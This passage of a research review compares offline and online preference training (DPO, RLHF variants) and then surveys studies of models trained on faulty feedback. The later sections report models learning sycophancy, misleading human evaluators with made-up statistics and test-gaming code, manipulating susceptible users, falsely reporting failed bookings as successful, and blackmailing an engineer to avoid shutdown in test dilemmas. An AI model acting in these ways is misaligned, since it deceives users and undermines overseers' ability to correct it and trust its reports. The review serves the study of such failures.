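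They also prove that DPO and reinforcement learning on a reward model can end at the same policy. Reward-model training and DPO maximise the same Bradley-Terry likelihood, the first over the rewards that the reward model can represent and the second over the implicit rewards of the possible policies. The DPO derivation already matches each reward to an ideal policy. If the two sets of rewards are the same, perfect reinforcement learning on the best reward model therefore yields the best DPO policy, for any number of preference pairs and any coverage.

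The proof doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' theorem in favour of RLHF. They capped the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit reward, so the two sets of rewards differed.

### Tests of rival explanations

In practice, online training did better than offline training even when Swamy and colleagues made the two as similar as they could. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model and the policy started from the same SFT checkpoint and learned from the same pairs. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair for DPO. The offline run used the same loss, settings and number of training steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the data.

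They then checked several explanations. Better control of the KL divergence can't account for the whole gap, because both runs used the same penalty. They also tested whether extra samples make the search for a good policy easier even if they carry no information, much as extra filled squares make a Sudoku easier. Adding prompts from the SFT data nearly tripled the number of online pairs but barely changed the win rate.

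The original pairs came from many different policies, and a reward model might also make better use of such varied data. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote every response and GPT-4o picked the winners. One round of online DPO from the SFT model now did about as well as offline DPO. But the offline DPO policy still improved after another round of training on new summaries that it wrote and the reward model ranked.

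Swamy and colleagues read this as evidence against varied data as the explanation. The result also suggests that fresh sampling matters. The reward model's labels were no better than GPT-4o's when both judged the SFT model's responses, and the gain appeared only when the samples came from the improved policy.

The last rival explanation was that reward models generalise better to new responses. A separate reward model did rank held-out pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, and it was better at picking the best of many fresh summaries. But it was also more accurate on pairs from the training distribution, so generalisation to new text can't be the root cause of its advantage.

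### Where checking is simpler than producing

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is a generation-verification gap, meaning that for many tasks, checking an answer is simpler than producing one. They give the example of a maze, where you can check a route by seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy needs the right direction at every square to produce one.

DPO has to learn the policy directly, which is harder than learning a reward model. Its implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and the right probability for each token depends on how good all the possible continuations would be. A separate reward model only has to score the finished text. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model will be more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, even though both could represent the same scores. Reinforcement learning then searches only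 among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the extra accuracy comes from assuming that good answers follow a simple rule.

If this account is right, the online advantage should vanish when checking an output is as hard as producing it. The researchers tried two such tasks. In the first, the summaries were two words long, which left almost nothing to plan, and online DPO improved on offline DPO by about one point at most. In the second, the true reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a reference summary appear in the output in the same order. A checker would have to memorise the reference summary for every post. Online DPO did not improve results on this task, although another pass of offline DPO still helped slightly.

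Both results have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so stored pairs cover them better, which is why Song and colleagues' theory would also predict a smaller gap. A reward model that can't memorise thousands of references will be inaccurate under ROUGE-L. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will close with enough data, but the gap didn't shrink over the range tested. The dataset may have been too small, as the paper suggests, but that makes the prediction hard to test.

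### Putting the preference model into an offline loss

If a separate preference model is the useful part, a developer could train one and skip the sampling. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, do this with a method called DP3O. They fit a preference model to the stored pairs and let $\hat p$ be its estimate of the probability that the chosen response is better. With $m$ as DPO's margin, the loss on a pair is

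$$-t\log\sigma(m)-(1-t)\log\sigma(-m),\qquad t=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p.$$

The recorded label has weight α. If α is 0.2 and the preference model gives 70%, the target $t$ is 76%, and the gradient is zero at a margin of 1.15. Conservative DPO has the same form but uses the same target for every pair. DP3O's targets differ between pairs, so clear-cut comparisons can count for more, as they can with the confidence weights of Afzali and colleagues.

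The controlled experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and single-turn prompts from the HH data. A larger "golden" reward model supplied the labels and the final scores. The preference model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy. The iterative runs had three rounds, each using a third of the prompts. The policy generated eight responses per prompt, and DPO trained it on the best and worst. The table shows the average of the win rates against the SFT model and against the dataset's chosen responses.

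| Responses | No separate preference model | Separate preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 63.3 (DPO) | 68.0 (DP3O) |
| Fresh | 66.8 | 72.7 |

In the lower left cell, the policy's own implicit reward ranked the fresh responses.

Zhang and colleagues stress the role of the preference model and describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but in their experiments fresh sampling helped nearly as much as the preference model. The preference model added 4.7 points with stored responses and 5.9 with fresh ones. Fresh responses added 3.5 points without the preference model and 4.7 with it. Iterative training with DP3O's soft targets scored highest, at 74.3, which is 6.3 points above offline DP3O. These results fit the earlier evidence for on-policy sampling, including Tang and colleagues', and add the preference model as a second cause of the gains.

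DP3O counts as a loss-level change because its preference model learns only from the stored pairs. DP3O closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO in 1.55 hours of training, against 2.67 hours for iterative DPO. Softer labels alone don't explain this, since conservative DPO scored only 54.7. The gains were smaller on larger chat models trained on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, DP3O's length-controlled score was 17.6% for Mistral 7B and 19.3% for Llama 3 8B. The corresponding DPO scores, taken from Meng and colleagues, were 15.1% and 18.2%.

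Another experiment helps explain why the same pairs yield a better preference model than policy. The researchers assigned the labels at random and trained a preference model and a DPO policy for three passes through the data. The policy memorised the labels, so its training loss fell almost to zero while its loss on correctly labelled pairs rose. The preference model's loss stayed near the level of guessing. The two models shared the same architecture except for the output layer, which has about 2,000 parameters in the preference model and 103 million in the policy. The equivalence proof would need the two sets of rewards to be equally easy to reach, and in practice they aren't. A model that is slow to memorise individual labels is also less likely to learn the accidental ones.

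### A policy that scores its own samples

In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Qwen 2.5 7B on the HH data. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, its win rate against the reference peaked and then fell, but its accuracy on held-out preference pairs kept rising and so did not reveal the decline. In a GRPO run with a fixed reward model, the reward and the win rate rose together throughout. But while the policies were still close to the reference, DPO had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence. Human labels seem to be the better guide near the stored responses, and feedback on fresh samples seems to become more valuable further away.

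Ultra-DPO combines the two without a reward model. It keeps the DPO loss on human-labelled pairs and also samples fresh responses, which it scores with the policy's own implicit reward. If $\beta_1$ is DPO's β and $\beta_2$ sets the KL penalty on fresh samples, the additional update is

$$\lambda(\beta_1-\beta_2)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

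Ultra-DPO uses the same expectation as HyPO, but adds it whenever $\beta_1$ exceeds $\beta_2$, whereas HyPO subtracts it. HyPO therefore pulls the policy back towards the reference policy, while Ultra-DPO makes the responses that have gained probability under DPO even more likely.

Oddly, opposite updates both improve on DPO. In He and colleagues' tests, setting $\beta_2$ at or above $\beta_1$ held the policy too close to the reference, and the win rate was low. Setting $\beta_2$ near zero made the divergence rise sharply and the win rate fall. The best direction probably depends on whether DPO has already moved the policy too far, as it may have with Song and colleagues' Pythia models, or not far enough.

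Weakening DPO's penalty did not have the same effect. When He et al. varied the penalty for each method, the offline methods' win rates collapsed at distances where Ultra-DPO's was still rising. Trained on half of the HH labels, Ultra-DPO also beat every other method trained on all of them. But it can't correct what DPO has learned wrongly, because the self-scoring step amplifies whatever the implicit reward scores highly. He et al. acknowledge that it also can't make up for preference data that are too sparse or unrepresentative.

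### When a fixed reward model cancels the benefit

The same study included online versions of three offline losses, each with a fixed reward model as the judge. The table shows win rates against the SFT model, judged by GPT-5.2, with length-controlled win rates in the second column.

| Method | HH | UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, offline | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO, online | 81.7 | 69.3 |
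| IPO, offline | 84.5 | 72.4 |
| IPO, online | 83.4 | 74.6 |
| SimPO, offline | 83.0 | 71.8 |
| SimPO, online | 81.2 | 74.0 |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8 | 77.9 |

Online training helped a little with UltraFeedback and appeared to hurt with HH. Scores on HH fell by 1.1 to 2.7 points, which is more than the standard deviations between runs, but each average covers only three runs, and a separate reward model used for evaluation scored the online versions higher on the same data. Still, neither dataset showed the 10-point advantage that Swamy and colleagues found on summaries.

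He and colleagues also found that the online policies' agreement with held-out human labels fell below 50% at high KL divergence, while Ultra-DPO's stayed above 55%. They attribute the fall partly to policies exploiting errors in the reward model. That may be right, but this agreement is a poor guide to the quality of generated text. Tang and colleagues' online policies also ranked slightly fewer than half of the stored pairs correctly, yet produced better responses, while He and colleagues' DPO run ranked more pairs correctly but produced worse responses.

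Stronger evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who added label noise by flipping 30% or 45% of the labels before fitting the preference model.

| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat plain DPO but had fallen behind DP3O. With 45% flipped, it lost to its SFT starting point on 83% of prompts and got worse with each round.

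Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of several samples makes a reward model's errors more harmful. Suppose eight responses are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-scoring response will have an error of about +1.42 and the bottom one −1.42. The scores then differ by about 2.8 entirely because of error, yet DPO treats the resulting preference as certain. DP3O avoids this selection step and keeps the preference model's uncertainty in its targets.

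A reward model can also become less accurate as training proceeds, even if every label is correct. According to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), it learns from the initial policy's outputs, which mostly have low rewards, so its scores become unreliable for the better responses that appear later in training. A fixed reward model therefore helps most early on, while the policy's outputs still resemble those that people judged. The usual remedy is to have people judge the new policy's outputs and retrain the reward model, which is effective but slow and expensive.

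### New judgements during training

To measure the value of new judgements, an experiment has to keep the number of judgements constant and change only when the developer collects them. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison, mostly on small tasks where a formula gives the true reward. In one task, the reward was the number of different nouns in a 50-token text.

The first experiments combined fresh samples with a fixed reward model. DPO trained on 50,000 judgements of stored responses reached 12 nouns. When a fixed reward model trained on the same judgements labelled fresh pairs for DPO, the count rose to 33.2. On a task of solving arithmetic expressions step by step, where a perfect solution has a reward of zero, the reward improved from −17.1 to −3.5. Neither gain required new judgements.

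D2PO collects preference judgements throughout training. It starts with 1,600 and collects another 1,000 to 4,000 on the current policy's responses, depending on the task. Each new batch trains both the policy and the reward model, and the reward model labels tens of thousands of further responses without more judgements. Singhal and colleagues compared D2PO with two alternatives that used the same total number of judgements: one that collected them all in advance and kept the reward model fixed, and one that collected them during training but had no reward model.

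D2PO reached a higher reward than both other methods on two tasks: using as many words as possible from a hidden list, and writing text that is more probable under a large model than under a small one. On the noun task, it reached the maximum reward sooner. The comparison with the fixed reward model isolates the value of fresh judgements, since both methods used fresh samples and a reward model. Singhal and colleagues also report higher rewards with at most 5,600 judgements in these experiments than with 50,000 collected in advance. But most of the tasks used a model with only 125 million parameters, and judgements computed by formulas don't contain the mistakes that people make.

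*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at a more realistic size, with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 varied prompts. The offline version of RLHF collects all labels on the starting model's responses, fits a reward model once, and then optimises the policy on fresh samples. The online version collects labels on the current policy's responses in batches of 64 and updates the reward model and the policy after every batch. Both versions use a reward model and train the policy on fresh samples, so they differ mainly in whether new labels keep the reward model up to date.

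The full online method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Fresh labels account for only part of this tenfold reduction. The method also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and uses it to choose which two responses to compare. It also adds a small positive constant to each reinforcement signal, and without this constant, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. The researchers project a thousandfold reduction at a million labels, but this extrapolates well beyond their data.

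One of their controls tests the opposite combination, fresh labels without a reward model. Updating the policy directly on each new label did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than the online method with a reward model. Singhal and colleagues found the same on two of their tasks. Fresh labels and a reward model are more useful together because the reward model can apply each new judgement to many other responses, while new judgements keep it accurate.

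Repeated collection also has diminishing returns. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a gold-standard reward model to simulate several rounds of labelling and retraining. Over-optimisation became milder each round as the learned reward models came closer to the gold standard, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting the policy from its original weights each round was the most reliable approach, although it left less room for optimisation.

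Formulas or models, not people, made the new judgements in these experiments. Asghari and colleagues used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human choices, both to label the responses and to compute the final win rates. Their result shows how quickly a policy can learn that reward model's preferences. If the reward model scored persuasive false answers above accurate ones, more efficient training would teach the policy to give such answers sooner, and the win rate would rise.

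## Audits and deployed models trained on mistaken feedback

Feedback that rewards the wrong answers has already shaped a widely used model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

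OpenAI trains its chat models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, which a user reposted on the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

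A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 1 higher. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the primary signal $1-w$, the flattering answer leads by $1.5w-0.5$, which is −0.05 at a weight of 30% and +0.10 at 40%. With β at 0.1, ideal RLHF training multiplies the odds of flattery over frankness by 0.6 at the 30% weight and by 2.7 at the 40% weight. Restoring the old weights would fix this, because the primary signal already scores the frank answer higher. If both signals scored the flattering answer higher, changing their weights would not help.

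Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it probably shared the bias of the new reward signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the model because users had reacted well to it, and later called that the wrong decision.

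The company then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the ratings are good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight. These changes improve how the company evaluates the finished model, but they do not by themselves change the feedback it trains on.

OpenAI's account is good evidence about what the company changed and which checks failed, especially since the company admits overruling its testers' doubts. It is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI published no sycophancy rates and no results from a training run without the thumbs signal. The rollback also reversed every change at once, so the model's recovery does not show which change was responsible.

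### Human approval without correctness

A controlled experiment can separate the effect of the judge from everything else in an update. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran one in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using human evaluators and two tasks whose correct answers the researchers knew. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, a DeepSeek coding model of the same size wrote programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, of which there were 34 on average.

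The researchers trained the models with PPO on imperfect rewards. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena comparisons and one trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments in this task. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, all of them simple.

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each question, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program. They earned more money for correct verdicts. The table shows the change in the share of outputs that people approved, how often their verdicts were wrong, and how often they approved an incorrect output.

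| Task and reward | Approval (points) | Wrong verdicts (%) | Incorrect outputs approved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, the evaluators were less accurate than random guessing.

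The decline followed a change in the models' outputs, not a drop in evaluators' effort. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the models were trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. After training, the question-answering model made up statistics, quoted the passage selectively and no longer contradicted itself when arguing for a wrong answer. The coding model wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs that passed the tests evaluators tended to write.

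The three-minute limit makes the result look worse than it would be for readers with more time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read, so people had to rely on the model's argument. Yet the people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit, and optimising against that reward model still produced more convincing errors. Their careful labels on one set of arguments did not keep the reward model from misjudging the new arguments that training produced.

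Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, meaning actual correctness. The models' correctness improved, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This control is the best evidence that the imperfect reward caused the problem, because the same training pipeline produced better answers when the reward was accurate.

As with random errors in a reward model, picking the best of several samples makes such a mistake more harmful. Suppose one response in a hundred is a persuasive falsehood that the judge scores above everything else. If training rewards the best of eight samples, it rewards a falsehood 7.7% of the time, and with 64 samples, 47% of the time.

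### Feedback from susceptible users

Thumbs ratings come from users, who, unlike paid annotators, have a personal stake in the answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated what could happen in four settings if a developer trained directly on such ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, language models playing users talked to the current model, and the researchers used KTO to train it on the conversations with especially good and especially bad ratings.

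| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | No mention of a failed booking | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step | A user who takes it and enjoys the short-term result | To leave out the harms |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

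The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues got similar results with a form of expert iteration, which repeatedly trains a model to imitate its own best-scoring responses. They expect models to learn manipulation from such feedback under any training method, and to learn it better under more powerful ones. Two methods are a small sample, but both make whatever earned good ratings more likely, which is a general reason to expect the same result from other methods that do this.

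In the therapy setting, the researchers then had only some users reward harmful advice. Background text implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they were only 2% of users, the model learned to identify them and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else proper advice.

The formula for the ideal RLHF policy explains why such a small share is enough. It sets the response probabilities for each prompt using the rewards for that prompt alone, so if the prompt reveals that a user is susceptible, the number of other users does not affect those probabilities. A smaller share gives the model fewer examples for learning to identify susceptible users, but it does not reduce the reward for manipulating them once the model can.

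Average scores can easily miss this. A model that manipulates every susceptible user and nobody else misbehaves in 2% of conversations, so a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including no such user. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, whose prompts may not contain the relevant cues.

Two attempted fixes did not solve the problem. Mixing safety data into training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Such a filter removes the manipulation it detects, so the manipulation it misses makes up a larger part of what remains.

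Williams and colleagues designed the users' feedback to reward harmful behaviour, and they acknowledge that the setting with risky advice is unrealistic. They also had another model write signs of gullibility into the users' descriptions, so real users may be harder to tell apart. The experiment shows what training does with exploitable feedback, but it doesn't measure how common such feedback is among real users.

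### A penalty for agreement

If a developer knows that the reward favours agreement with the user, the obvious correction is to subtract the excess. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a penalty of this kind. In its simplest form, let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if a response endorses the user's stated view and 0 if it does not. The corrected reward is

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda A(x,y),$$

with λ just large enough to keep training from increasing agreement above the reference policy's level.

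The penalty lowers agreement while changing the ordinary RLHF policy as little as possible. Multiplying that policy's probability of each agreeing response by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$, then rescaling all probabilities, gives the policy closest to it in KL divergence among those that keep average agreement below a given limit. Ordinary RLHF already multiplies reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the result is exactly the ideal policy for the reward $r-\lambda A$.

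Suppose the reference policy endorses a user's false claim 30% of the time, the reward model scores agreement 0.2 higher, and β is 0.1. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^2$, about 7.4, which raises its probability to 76%. Subtracting a penalty of 0.2 from the reward for agreement returns the probability to 30%. The correction therefore stops training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove the sycophancy already in the reference policy.

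The same idea would work with stored pairs. Replacing length with agreement in the derivation of the length penalty adds $\lambda(A_c-A_r)$ to DPO's margin.

Both versions need a reliable detector of agreement. As with flattery, counting agreement is not enough, because the detector must also judge whether the user is right. The paper cites a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted an agreement signal from the reward, which reduced sycophancy when they picked the best of several samples. They did not train a policy on the corrected reward.

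*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. Its argument is that when an annotator reduces a complicated judgement to a choice between two responses, much of what makes one better is lost, while agreement with the user remains as an easy sign of quality. This holds for judges who share a liking for agreement, as the 70/30 example showed, but not for all preference data, since Tülu 3's judged pairs slightly reduced sycophancy in the tests by Blank and colleagues.

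### Help for the judge

A more direct remedy is to make the evaluator harder to fool. Wen and colleagues list several ways language models can help a human evaluator. A model can split a task into parts that are easier to check, generate test cases for a program, or write a critique that points out possible errors. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, so the evaluator hears arguments both for and against a wrong answer.

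Their coding results suggest why generated tests might help. After training, incorrect programs could pass every test the evaluators wrote, even where the trained model passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model. A program that passes 26.8% of the available tests has about a 2% chance of passing three picked at random. The evaluators' tests were easier to pass because they were simple and predictable. A tool that produced large or unusual inputs would catch many of these programs, even if the evaluator didn't understand the code.

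As of 2024, most studies of assisted judging had not tested the help on subtle, misleading errors. Wen and colleagues name only one exception, Saunders and colleagues' 2022 study of critiques. Ordinary mistakes are a poor sample of the mistakes that survive training. An aid might greatly improve a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, yet the next round of training would reinforce the kinds of errors the judge still misses. The training runs on the true reward indicate how much a perfect judge could improve results, but a person with a real aid would fall somewhere between a perfect judge and an unaided person.

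Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected bad programs from a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. But the probe did little better than guessing on the model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary RLHF, where the fault arose from faulty rewards instead of being planted.

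That result covers one method and a small, older model, but the need for such tools has grown. A judge can also read a model's written reasoning, but Williams and colleagues found that after training, this reasoning tended to justify whatever had earned reward. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. A judge who sees only text has less evidence when models leave more of their reasoning unwritten, which is one reason the company's interpretability team now works on monitoring internal activations directly.

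### Training on reasons and on different situations

Anthropic has also described in detail how it repaired a fault that its own audits found. In tests with fictional dilemmas, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to safety training that didn't cover such situations. The training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, while the tests had the model act independently with tools such as email. The researchers found no sign that training had rewarded blackmail, since further reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness made it rarer.

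The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas much like those in the tests. Another model checked that every response avoided the unethical option. They then improved the responses by generating them with added instructions, such as to be honest and to leave final decisions to people. They removed those instructions before training. The new responses discussed the ethical reasons for a choice instead of merely making it. In a third dataset, a user rather than the model faced the dilemma and asked the model for advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

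| Training data | Tokens (millions) | Misaligned responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, correct action | 30 | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, with reasons | 30 | about 3 |
| Similar dilemmas, with reasons | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users | 3 | about 1 |
| Advice to users, without final rewriting | 3 | 19 |

When the researchers selected responses with the preference model that Anthropic was using for RLHF at the time, the result was even worse than the 15% in the second row. They believe this model was poor at recognising proper behaviour in such situations. Optimising more closely against it would not have improved the result.

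Training on similar dilemmas improved scores on these tests but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall score in those audits. Anthropic also trained a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the tests. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that direct training can therefore make a fault harder to detect without removing it.

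The improvement also depended on rewriting the answers. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and revised it. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The similar dilemmas never went through this step, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage on the audits came from the new situation rather than from better answers. The repair required new responses and a more explicit standard for judging them.

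Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on texts about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AI systems behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models can learn different values from identical alignment training if they are first trained on documents describing different intended behaviour. The alignment examples alone therefore do not determine how a model will act in a new situation, much as stored pairs do not determine the probability of an unseen response.

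Lindsey is less hopeful, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues selected the methods that generalized best and tested them mostly on mid-sized and small models, while Lindsey describes alignment training in general. But Lindsey offers a summary judgement rather than a measured rate, so we can't infer from it how often methods such as the advice data fail.

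*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits with long conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse. But the agents could measure their progress because each failure already had a public benchmark, whereas OpenAI's release process had no such measure for sycophancy in April 2025.

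Anthropic's experiments support firmer conclusions about cause than OpenAI's account because they start from the same model and change the training data in known ways. But Anthropic built the models, the constitution and most of the tests, and Kutasov and colleagues caution that other developers may get different results. They also accept that a score of zero on the dilemmas does not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards in its training environments, which would require rewards consistent with the constitution.
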